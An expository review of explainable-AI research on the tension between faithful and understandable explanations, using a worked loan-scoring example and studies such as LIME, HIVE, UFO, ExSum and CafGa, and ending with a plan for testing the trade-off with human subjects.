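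A small effect can also decide a case. Suppose another applicant scores −0.05, including the same −0.06 for postcode. With an average postcode, the score would be +0.01 and the lender would approve the loan. If this applicant's largest contributions are also income, debt and late payments, the short list will omit the postcode even though it made the difference.

Grouping can hide the postcode as well. The lender gave it its own line, but could have combined it with job tenure under "Stability", since both reflect how settled a person is. Tenure adds 0.04 and postcode subtracts 0.06, so the group's contribution is −0.02. The three groups still add up to −0.12, every line is true, and the explanation would pass a deletion test that removes whole groups. But it hides most of the postcode's effect, because tenure offsets 0.04 of the 0.06.

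A lender with something to hide could deliberately choose its groups this way. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that hid a bail model's unfairness persuaded 47 law students to trust it more. Unlike those explanations, the "Stability" group doesn't misrepresent the model it explains, so a rule against false explanations wouldn't be enough to stop the lender.

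### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the model's reasoning. They consider this confusion dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case of all. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote can produce such explanations, because it learns to sound reasonable with no guarantee that it describes the model. The same worry applies to the reasons language models give for their own answers.

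Some researchers conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

Better performance with an explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users who distrust the heatmaps that highlight punctuation will make better decisions, although every heatmap misrepresents what drove the output. These heatmaps might satisfy someone who only wants to know when to rely on the classifier, but they would be useless to anyone who wanted to predict what it does with a new sentence or challenge its reasons.

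Plausibility is nevertheless a very common criterion for evaluating explanations. Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their explanations quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any other criterion. Plausibility is usually measured with an overlap test.

Jin and colleagues accept the usual defence of plausible explanations, that people understand them more easily, but deny that understanding requires plausibility. In their example, a model that tells bees from flies relies on the flowers around the insect. A heatmap over the flowers with no caption would puzzle most people. If a caption names the flowers, they can see what the model is doing, even though they think it a bad way to recognise a bee. A designer who selected explanations for plausibility would discard this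 one and lose the best evidence that the model has learned the wrong thing.

When an explanation looks unreasonable, either the model or the explanation method may be at fault, as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, notes in discussing work by Gilpin and colleagues. A plausibility score cannot distinguish these cases because it draws on prior knowledge, which *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out is independent of the model.

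Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on what persuasive explanations can do for people who make decisions with a model's help. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *h* the person's accuracy without help, and *a* the share of the model's answers that the person accepts. Suppose that explanations are just as convincing when the model is wrong as when it is right. In the simplest case, where the person is equally accurate on the answers they accept and those they reject,

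team accuracy = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

This is a weighted average of *m* and *h*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If the model is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and the person accepts 70% of the model's answers, the team is right 87% of the time. More persuasive explanations would raise *a*, but even at 100% the team would only match the model. For the team to beat both the model and the person, the person has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, by a wide enough margin. If the person accepted 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the team would be right about 95% of the time.

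Some researchers want to keep plausibility as a criterion. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats it as a prerequisite for intelligibility because it is important to how people make sense of things, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, includes it among the desired properties of an explanation. The flowers with a caption are a fair counterexample to the claim that plausibility is strictly necessary for intelligibility, but they don't show that implausible explanations are usually as easy to follow as plausible ones.

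*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) takes the opposite side more firmly. It reports that users never expressed a wish to understand a model's mechanics, and infers that strict fidelity aims at the wrong kind of understanding. Yet one of the experts it quotes warned that a false explanation could be more fatal in critical medical uses. The inference is also hasty, because a loan applicant with no interest in how the lender's model works may still care a great deal whether it used their postcode.

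### When people misread a faithful explanation

Faithfulness alone doesn't prevent false beliefs. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) examines text classifiers that work in two stages. A "selector" picks some of the words, and a "predictor" classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers have generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation, because the predictor provably receives no other input.

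But the selector can make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of which words to highlight. For example, it could highlight words near the beginning of a review if the review is positive and near the end if it is negative. The predictor could then rely on the words' position and ignore their meaning. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the decisions of existing two-stage models from the pattern of highlighting alone. On news articles in four categories, where random guessing gets 25%, it was right 35–42% of the time, depending on the model. The pattern therefore carried information that no reader would think to look for, although this doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

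The selector may also highlight an acceptable reason instead of the real one. In an invented film review, the writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and has learned from human examples to highlight words that people consider proper reasons. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then highlights "disappointed". The predictor does use "disappointed", so the explanation is faithful to the second stage, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision. As in the postcode problem, the real cause is hidden, but here the system has learned to hide it without anyone intending that.

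In another of their examples, two imaginary models classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights enough of the text to summarise it. The single word is easier to understand but much less useful, because the part of the model that selects words must already have weighed up the review before choosing it. A customer couldn't tell from "nice" whether the holder's sturdiness had affected the classification.

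Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to the way people read explanations. People attribute intentions to a system, as they do to each other. A reader who sees highlighted words will probably assume either that they summarise the text or that they are evidence for a decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* therefore adds a requirement to faithfulness. An explanation method is "human-aligned" if the model also behaves as people will assume from the explanation.

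Their proposed fix changes the order of the steps so that the model first decides from the whole text. A selector then picks some words to highlight, and a check confirms that the model makes the same decision from those words alone. The highlighted words may not be all the evidence, but the reader can rely on them to support the decision. On this view, an explanation can be brief and incomplete as long as people will interpret it correctly.

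### Do readers fill the gaps?

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested what people infer when an explanation leaves information out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as age and glucose. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any mistake came from how people read the explanation.

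Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- the whole model, as a decision tree or an equation with its coefficients;
- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall;
- a map of how the prediction for one person changes as two measurements vary;
- a counterfactual, meaning a small change to one person's measurements that would have changed the prediction.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Participants could judge one from the explanation. The other was about something relevant that the explanation left open, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For instance, one statement claimed that higher BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, but the bar chart showed only that a measurement mattered, not whether higher values raised or lowered the risk.

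| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the study's regression coefficients. Random guessing would get a third of the answers right, so with three of the four kinds of explanation, people did worse than chance on questions the explanation left open. People who did well on questions about the stated information were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. With the bar chart and the whole model, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly declined to.

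Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to misinterpret explanations that are easy to understand. Their results support this less firmly than the existence of gap-filling. On the information left open, the two easiest explanations did not differ significantly from the whole model. Only the counterfactual differed significantly, and it did better, even though it is just a short sentence. The study also needed different statements for each kind of explanation, which may account for some of the differences. And people may be reluctant to answer "cannot infer" in a quiz, which would make gap-filling look more common than it is.

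In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues measured how often explanations convince people that a model's wrong predictions are correct. In one task, participants saw an image and a model's explanation of its prediction, without the name of the predicted class, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers tested four explanation methods on pictures of birds and two of those methods on everyday images as well, with 50 people for each test. On average, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

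The explanations were somewhat informative. With GradCAM, a common type of heatmap, people believed 72% of the correct bird predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet, which matches parts of a picture to parts of training images, they believed 73% and 54%. But a gap as small as GradCAM's doesn't help much. If people accepted answers from the 90% accurate model in the earlier example at GradCAM's rates, the team would be right about 88% of the time, which is worse than the model alone.

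Kim and colleagues had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much of this belief the explanations caused. They left out such a group because the class names were hidden, and its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. A second task avoided the problem by showing four predictions with their explanations side by side and asking which was correct. Averaged over the tests, people chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations helped somewhat, but far too little for anyone to rely on them to catch errors.

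Experts can be too trusting as well. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools to examine a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age, and participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems the task was designed to reveal. One wrote that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence and, though unsure why, said that it "makes sense". Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

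A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had absorbed something from the charts. But they were no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready to deploy than not. Some cited performance figures or their own experience as the reason, so the charts may not have influenced the decision much. More experienced respondents were less easily misled.

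### What defenders of simpler explanations can reply

Much of this evidence counts against detailed explanations too. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who were shown the whole model were right about its contents only half the time and also drew conclusions it didn't support. Some of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied saw charts of a model that adds up a separate contribution for each feature, much as the lender's does, so the charts described the model exactly. These data scientists still over-trusted the charts, although people in the survey read them more accurately than the SHAP charts of a more complicated model.

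*HIVE* raises a similar problem for Rudin's remedy. Three of its four methods were models designed to be interpretable, including ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop, and people believed more than half of the wrong predictions from each of them. A model that bases its decision on the resemblance between two image patches can report this faithfully, but readers will understand "resemblance" in their own way. For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges such comparisons in a tree, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the model's was only 0.06. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" still need to be checked.

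Jacovi and Goldberg themselves argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information. Critics can always find an input on which an approximation fails, so every method is unfaithful by a strict standard, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never exist. They would rather know when an explanation is faithful enough to use. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. Knowing this would partly answer Rudin, since an explanation that is wrong for a tenth of applicants is much less dangerous if the lender knows which tenth. But Jacovi and Goldberg left other researchers to work out how to measure degrees of faithfulness.

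A designer can also tell readers what an explanation omits, for example by adding, "These are the three largest of eight factors, and your postcode was one of the others." But it is hard to know which omissions to mention, because any explanation leaves out far more than it contains. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) think that listing everything missing would be impractical and would overwhelm people.

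They propose pairing explanations instead, so that each one corrects the most likely misreading of the other. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart attack, and a feature attribution shows cholesterol as the largest factor. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual could show that the prediction would change with lower blood pressure and more exercise. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, but the attribution shows that it does.

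They also suggest a way to score possible pairs:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, and IG is the amount the second adds. A good pair shares enough for the reader to connect the two explanations, but not so much that the second is redundant. The formula is more of a guide than a working measure, because Xuan and colleagues suggest only rough stand-ins for H, such as the number of features or the length of the explanation. They had not yet tested the pairs on users and acknowledge that two explanations might overload people.

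Pairing explanations helps only with misreadings that the designer foresees. The lender could say "mostly your credit record" and add "with an average debt, you would have got the loan". This would tell the applicant what to fix, but neither statement mentions the postcode, though both are true. Someone has to decide in advance that the postcode is important enough to include, and the lender may have good reasons to leave it out.

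The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the reader of a simple explanation knows its limits. Suppose an applicant is told that a decision was based on "mostly your credit record". If they take this as a rough answer and assume that other things counted too, they have lost some detail but believe nothing false. But if they conclude that their postcode played no part when it did, the true statement has misled them, and they will probably never ask about the postcode.

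## The case that an explanation can be both faithful and understandable

A designer can sometimes make an explanation more faithful without making it harder to understand. If a list of five reasons is less faithful than the best possible list of five, the designer can improve it without making it longer. The arguments for coarser explanations and for more faithful ones both assume a trade-off, but the trade-off starts only when no such improvement is left. Covert and colleagues therefore treat simplicity as something a designer can adjust to suit the user. Researchers who want both properties have tried to compute the best explanation of a given length, to choose units that each cover more, so that fewer are needed, and to show a short explanation first with the rest available on request.

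### LIME and its cap on length

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) settle for local faithfulness in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where an explanation has to match the model only on inputs similar to the one in question. As Subhash and colleagues write, explaining one prediction at a time allows an explanation to be faithful for similar inputs and still simple.

Their method, LIME, fits a surrogate model to each prediction. It looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

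L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the original model and Ω(g) is the surrogate's complexity, such as the number of features it uses or the depth of a decision tree. L is the surrogate's error near the input:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Each *z* is a copy of the input that LIME has altered by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image. LIME runs the model on every copy and compares the model's output with the surrogate's. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are more similar to the original, so they count more in the comparison.

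Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for any explanation with up to *K* words and to infinity for a longer one. *K* is therefore a hard cap, and despite the plus sign, the formula sets no exchange rate between error and complexity. Finding the exact optimum would take too long, so LIME picks *K* words with a standard statistical technique (Lasso) and then fits their weights separately.

A cap makes it easy to measure how much faithfulness a shorter explanation loses. Suppose we randomly switch each of the loan applicant's eight features between its actual value and the average value. The best one-feature surrogate typically misses the model's score by 0.18. With three features the error falls to 0.08, with five to 0.04, and with all eight to zero. These figures measure how much extra features add to faithfulness, but not how many features an applicant can absorb. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest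 that the cap, *K*, could be as large as the user can handle, but they leave it to others to find out how large that is.

An explanation can sometimes be made much simpler with very little loss of faithfulness. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) presents a method for finding a small set of features that is enough to make a model's output nearly certain. It reports that in a test on 50 images of handwritten digits, explanations got much smaller once the required certainty dropped even slightly below 100%.

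Short explanations can also reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader can see from just a few highlighted words that the classifier has learned a quirk of the data.

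But LIME's result depends on how it defines the neighbourhood. One variant of the lender's model, for example, subtracts 0.45 only from applicants with both high debt and late payments. If all combinations of the two features have equal weight, the best surrogate that adds up separate effects (plus a constant) gives each feature −0.225. If the copy with both features removed has almost no weight, each feature gets nearly −0.45, the same as when the features are removed one at a time. Each surrogate is the most faithful one for its own neighbourhood, but the applicant sees only the numbers and not which neighbourhood was used.

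Most models are simpler within a small neighbourhood, so shrinking the neighbourhood can make a surrogate more faithful. But Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that LIME's surrogate can degenerate when the neighbourhood becomes too small, and they redesigned the method to prevent this.

The surrogate also cannot express some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", which no list of image patches can explain because the colour is everywhere. A weighted sum also fails if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input. LIME can at least estimate its own error on the altered copies and show it to the user. *LIMEtree* (2020) instead uses a more expressive surrogate, a decision tree, which can represent combinations such as "high debt and late payments". One variant guarantees that the tree matches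 the model exactly for certain kinds of explanation.

### Computing the best explanation for a chosen balance

A user may care about more than error and length. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, propose a method called POE that chooses attributions to minimise a weighted sum of up to four quantities:

- **unfaithfulness**, the squared difference between the attributions and the model's gradient (or, in another version, between the model's output and the output the attributions imply);
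- **lack of robustness**, the extent to which attributions differ between inputs;
- **lack of smoothness**, the extent to which attributions differ between similar features, such as neighbouring pixels;
- **complexity**, the sum of the attributions' sizes, ignoring their signs.

The user sets the weights. If only unfaithfulness and complexity count, the user can work out the optimal explanation by hand. Every attribution moves towards zero by the complexity weight divided by twice the faithfulness weight, and any attribution closer to zero than that becomes zero. With a complexity weight of 0.14 and a faithfulness weight of 1, the shift is 0.07. In the loan example, this removes job tenure, account age and postcode, and shrinks income from +0.30 to +0.23 and debt from −0.25 to −0.18. The optimal explanation for these weights is therefore shorter, but it understates every contribution it keeps.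 LIME avoids this distortion because it refits its coefficients after choosing the features.

Tadesse and colleagues tested POE mostly on mathematical functions of three variables, including cubics, sine waves and exponentials. For most of the functions, only POE covered the whole range of best trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an input, both have a setting for the size of the neighbourhood. On the cubic function, a larger neighbourhood made SmoothGrad less faithful and had no effect on its robustness, although researchers often assume that a larger neighbourhood makes explanations more robust but less faithful. On the exponential function, changing the setting could make explanations both less faithful and less robust.

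These results support the idea that some popular explanations could be improved on one property without getting worse on another. LIME and SmoothGrad's weaker results are less surprising than they look, because POE directly minimises the quantities being compared and those two methods don't. The experiments also involved no human readers. POE can compute the best explanation for any set of weights, but a designer still has to choose the weights. Tadesse and colleagues suggest basing that choice on the task, and cite evidence that auditors do better with faithful explanations, however complex, while people who have to predict how a model would respond to changed inputs do better with robust ones.

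### What a more understandable format costs

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much faithfulness an image classifier's explanation loses when it gets easier to read. The method explains the classifier with concepts people can name, such as "bed" or "pillow". It estimates which concepts are in a picture, then predicts the classifier's output from a weighted sum of them.

UFO has separate settings for faithfulness and understandability. The lower practical level of faithfulness requires the explanation to reproduce only the classifier's top prediction, and the higher one requires it to reproduce all of the classifier's scores. An even stricter level would require a match on every possible image, which is not feasible to compute. From least to most understandable, the explanation can give each concept an unrestricted number, give it a probability, or mark it as present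 or absent.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tried these settings on a scene-recognition network, using nearly 20,000 photos in which people had labelled the objects. The table shows the average distance between the classifier's scores and the explanation's when the explanation had to reproduce every score. A smaller distance means a more faithful explanation.

| Classifier | Concepts as unrestricted numbers | Concepts as present or absent |
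|---|---|---|
| 2 classes (indoor or outdoor) | 0.93 | 4.20 |
| 16 groups of scenes | 1.26 | 2.95 |
| 365 scenes (20 explained) | 2.20 | 4.12 |

The simplest format was therefore about two to four and a half times as far from the classifier as the most detailed one. The pattern was less regular for probabilities and for explanations that had to reproduce only the top choice.

The simpler format accounts for only part of this loss. The present-or-absent marks come from the human labels, whereas the unrestricted numbers come from the classifier's internal features. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that these numbers could carry other information, possibly including concepts that nobody labelled. A high number for "bed" might then partly reflect something else in the room. If so, the detailed version imitates the classifier well partly because its numbers reflect more than the concepts they are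 named after.

The settings also changed which concepts appeared. With concepts marked as present or absent, the three most important for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when the explanation reproduced all the scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it reproduced only the top choice. Across all six combinations of settings, two explanations of the same class typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts. So a simpler UFO explanation does not summarize a more detailed one, and a user who switches between them may form incompatible ideas about the classifier.

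Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't test whether people found the "most understandable" format easier to understand. Their limit of 16 or 32 concepts per explanation draws on *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), a study in which participants saw how correctness rises with the number of concepts and were asked how many they would prefer.

### Measuring how vague a claim is

The tuning methods described so far adjust length, format or the attributions themselves. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) offers a way to adjust how strong a claim is. People who look at a few explanations usually draw a general conclusion, such as "positive words get high attributions". ExSum turns such a conclusion into a rule specifying which words it covers and the range their attributions should fall in. It then scores the rule in three ways.

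Suppose a classifier's explanations contain 100 word attributions, ten of them for very positive words, and someone proposes that very positive words get attributions of at least 0.4.

- **Coverage** is the share of words that the rule applies to, here 10%.
- **Validity** is how often the rule is right about those words. If four of the ten do get at least 0.4, validity is 40%.
- **Sharpness** is, roughly, the share of all attributions that the range rules out. If only five of the 100 attributions are 0.4 or more, sharpness is 95%.

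Lowering the limit to −0.1 might let nine of the ten positive words satisfy the rule, which would raise validity to 90%. But if 70 of all 100 words satisfy it, sharpness falls to 30%.

Zhou and colleagues found much the same with a real classifier of film reviews. In one review, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.479, and a reader would naturally expect even more positive words, such as "flawless", to score at least as high. These more positive words make up 1.6% of the text.

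| Range the rule allows | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The first rule is almost always wrong. The second is usually right, but a word picked at random would satisfy it about 71% of the time, so it isn't very specific to positive words. Only 64% of words like "for" and "the" had attributions between −0.05 and 0.05, so the expectation that a sentiment classifier ignores such words was also often wrong.

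This defines vagueness exactly, as low sharpness. A claim that allows every possible attribution is always valid but has a sharpness of zero. Being true is therefore not enough to justify a vague explanation. A lender could check how often "mostly your credit record" holds for the applicants who receive it, but if it holds almost as often for everyone else, those applicants learn hardly anything from it about their own applications.

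ExSum compares a rule with the attributions, not with the model itself. If the attributions are unfaithful, a valid and sharp rule can still describe the model wrongly.

### Grouping words and features

Grouping features reduces the number of items in an explanation while keeping its claims exact, as with the lender's three groups. When features act together, grouping can also remove an arbitrary choice. A list of single features has to split the 0.45 for high debt combined with late payments, but a credit record group can include all of it. The applicant still doesn't learn that fixing either problem would be enough.

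Interactions that cross group boundaries cause more trouble. Suppose the model subtracts 0.45 only when high debt, late payments and a short job tenure occur together. The Shapley value gives each feature −0.15, so debt and late payments add up to −0.30 for the credit record. Treating the credit record as a single unit from the start gives it −0.225, the same as job tenure. Both explanations have the right total, but neither shows that the effect depends on job tenure and the credit record together.

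Groups can also combine effects with opposite signs, as the "Stability" group did with postcode and job tenure. A designer can prevent this by giving separate positive and negative totals for each group. "Stability: +0.04 and −0.06" is nearly as short as "Stability: −0.02", and it shows the applicant that something in the group counted against them.

For text, the obvious groups are phrases and sentences. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared highlights on single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Pairs matter because the models judged whether one text supports or contradicts another. Sun points out in a later thesis that highlighting a name in both texts doesn't show that the model connected the two mentions. The study made 12 comparisons, across two models, two datasets and three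 attribution techniques, and adjusted for the number of tokens in each type of highlight.

Whether coarser units reduced faithfulness depended on the test. When the test was whether removing the highlighted text changed the prediction, single tokens did best in seven of the 12 comparisons. When it was whether the highlighted text alone preserved the prediction, phrase pairs did best in seven. Sun and colleagues attribute both results to context. Phrases include words that don't influence the prediction, so removing a phrase has less effect, but phrases also make more sense on their own. Measured by entropy, phrase pairs were about as complex as single tokens, and token pairs were more complex than either.

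Each phrase pair's score was an average over its token pairs, so these groups, unlike the lender's, don't preserve the total. The models, BERT and BART, are also small by current standards.

Phrase pairs did best in nine of 12 comparisons at helping a simulator predict the model's output, with gains of up to 7.9 points over no explanation. These results seem to support coarser units, but the simulator was another neural network. Sun and colleagues justify using a network in place of people by citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with human judgements of how useful explanations are. However, a network doesn't have the difficulty people have with long lists and crowded displays, so the scores can't show whether phrases help people by giving them less to process.

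Users can also choose the groups themselves. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for this. In its example, a language model correctly advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. With one attribution per sentence, the explanation highlighted the right sentences but didn't show whether the model's answer depended on tartare being the *only* dish. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest and ran the attribution again. The new explanation gave the important phrases high scores, and its fidelity, measured by deletion and insertion tests, rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The best grouping here used small units for the parts that mattered and large ones elsewhere.

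Boyle and colleagues had ten people make explanations with the tool. Four machine learning experts then chose the most helpful of three explanations for each of ten items. They preferred the human-made ones 64% of the time, compared with 28% for MExGen and 8% for PartitionSHAP, which group words automatically. The people who made the explanations also said the tool helped them understand the language model. The four non-experts among them gave it an average rating of 6.3 out of 7 for this, and the six experts gave it 5.8. But the non-experts found the tool hard to use, rating its ease of use at 3.0.

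These are ratings and preferences from very few people, and none of them had to predict what the language model would do. People who choose the groups may pick ones that confirm what they already believe. CafGa displays the fidelity test partly to counter this risk.

Automatic grouping has a different weakness. As Boyle and colleagues describe it, MExGen starts with large units such as paragraphs and splits only the one with the highest attribution, so it can miss important details in the other units. A paragraph that contains one strong reason for the output and one strong reason against it could have an attribution near zero, and then MExGen would never split it.

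### Starting simple and opening into detail

A designer may not need to pick a single level of detail. Software has long used progressive disclosure, showing the basics first and revealing more when the user asks. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) traces the idea to the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and proposes applying it to AI. A user might first see a risk score with a short written explanation, then more detail at each request, and finally an interactive tool for trying changes to the input.

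Layers work only if they agree with each other. The lender's three groups can be split into eight contributions without contradiction, because the contributions in each group add up to that group's total. UFO's settings would make poor layers, since each setting can use different concepts. *Incremental XAI* (2024) makes this agreement a design goal, so that what people remember from the simple explanation remains useful when they move to a more detailed one.

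People may also never open the layer they need. *Better Together?* (2024) describes a study in which explanations had three levels of detail. Some participants said the information most critical to them was in the third, deepest level, and several answered the study's questions by intuition instead of searching. A postcode that appears only after two taps may help the loan applicant little more than one left off the list.

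Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested whether progressive disclosure makes detail easier to handle. Their explanations described an AI system's training data, including how it was collected and what it contained. In a 2×2 study with 32 participants, the explanations were either summary or detailed, and appeared either all at once or progressively.

Participants preferred the detailed explanations and gave higher ratings for trust, fairness and their own understanding with them, even though the detail took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure made people feel that they had learned more, but it did not effectively reduce the effort. This is a problem for the theory behind layering, which assumes that people find detail less tiring when it arrives in steps.

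With only 32 participants, the study can't rule out a useful reduction in effort. If half of them saw the progressive versions and half did not, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is very large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. There may also have been little effort to reduce, since the average for the detailed explanations was a moderate 3.5 on a seven-point scale. A project page for the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), presents detail with progressive disclosure as clearly the best option, requiring no more effort than a summary, but the published abstract doesn't support the claim about effort.

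In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt themselves warn against reading too much into the high ratings. They tried to measure actual understanding by having people list a system's advantages and disadvantages, but they consider this a weak measure because people can defensibly draw different conclusions from the same facts. Participants read the detailed explanations selectively, so they may have felt that they understood more than they did. The summaries sometimes left people doubtful, which Anik and Bunt treat as a risk, but a reader who doubts a summary may at least realise that something is missing.

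The study was also about descriptions of training data, which are text that people can skim. Its results may not apply to feature attributions, where extra detail usually means more numbers or more highlighted words.

### Simple explanations and sensible ones

Most of these methods represent understandability with something a computer can calculate, such as the number of features or the entropy of the attributions. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues checked what entropy captures in a 2025 workshop paper, *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*. Three annotators compared pairs of explanations for film review classifiers and chose which explanation in each pair was simpler, which put more emphasis on the words they would have paid attention to, and which was easier to make sense of.

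Entropy measured simplicity fairly well. Its correlation with the annotators' choice of the simpler explanation was −0.63 (negative because lower entropy means a simpler explanation), and the annotators agreed closely on that choice. But the simpler explanation was only slightly more likely to be the easier one to make sense of, with a correlation of 0.27. The annotators also disagreed a good deal about which explanations made sense, so no single formula could have matched all three well. Blom and colleagues similarly found that people's satisfaction with an explanation depended on whether its causes fitted together, not on simplicity itself.

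Even hard cases can have simple explanations. Sinha and colleagues looked at sentence pairs that people found hard to classify, judging by how much they disagreed about the label. The explanations for these pairs were hardly more complex than those for the rest, so a short, clear highlight doesn't indicate that the case was clear-cut.

Sinha and colleagues studied 24 classifiers and found that, across four datasets, the best had more complex explanations than the worst. They advise against optimising explanations for simplicity. A developer who chose between models by how simple their explanations looked could easily end up with a less accurate model.

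## How to test the trade-off with human subjects

Formulas such as entropy don't measure what readers learn from an explanation, so only an experiment with people can show whether a simpler explanation teaches them more. If simplicity is worth some loss of faithfulness, people who read a coarser, less faithful explanation of a model should reach more accurate conclusions about it than people who read a finer, more faithful one. A researcher can test this by giving each explanation to a different group and asking both groups the same questions about the model.

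The choice of questions can determine which explanation scores better. In the lender's case, questions about whole groups of features would favour the three group totals, and questions about single features would favour the eight contributions. So the researcher has to choose the mix of questions in advance, preferably to match what real readers will need to know.

The prediction fails if readers of the finer, more faithful explanation do better, or if the experiment is precise enough to rule out any worthwhile advantage for the coarser one. A statistically insignificant difference doesn't refute the prediction, because the experiment may have had too few participants. A coarse explanation beating an equally faithful fine one wouldn't support the prediction, because the benefit would require no loss of faithfulness.

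### What to measure

Researchers can test what people have learned about a model in several ways, but people can do well on all of these tests without having learned anything.

| Measure | Question in the lender's case | How to do well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the model approve this new applicant? | Guess what a sensible lender would do |
| Counterfactual simulation | Would it still refuse this applicant if the debt were average? | Assume that one change never alters a decision |
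| Finding a planted bias | Does the model use postcode? | Suspect postcode from the start |
| Catching errors | Is this refusal a mistake? | Judge the applicant and ignore the model |
| Stating the rule | How does the model decide? | Give an answer too vague to mark wrong |

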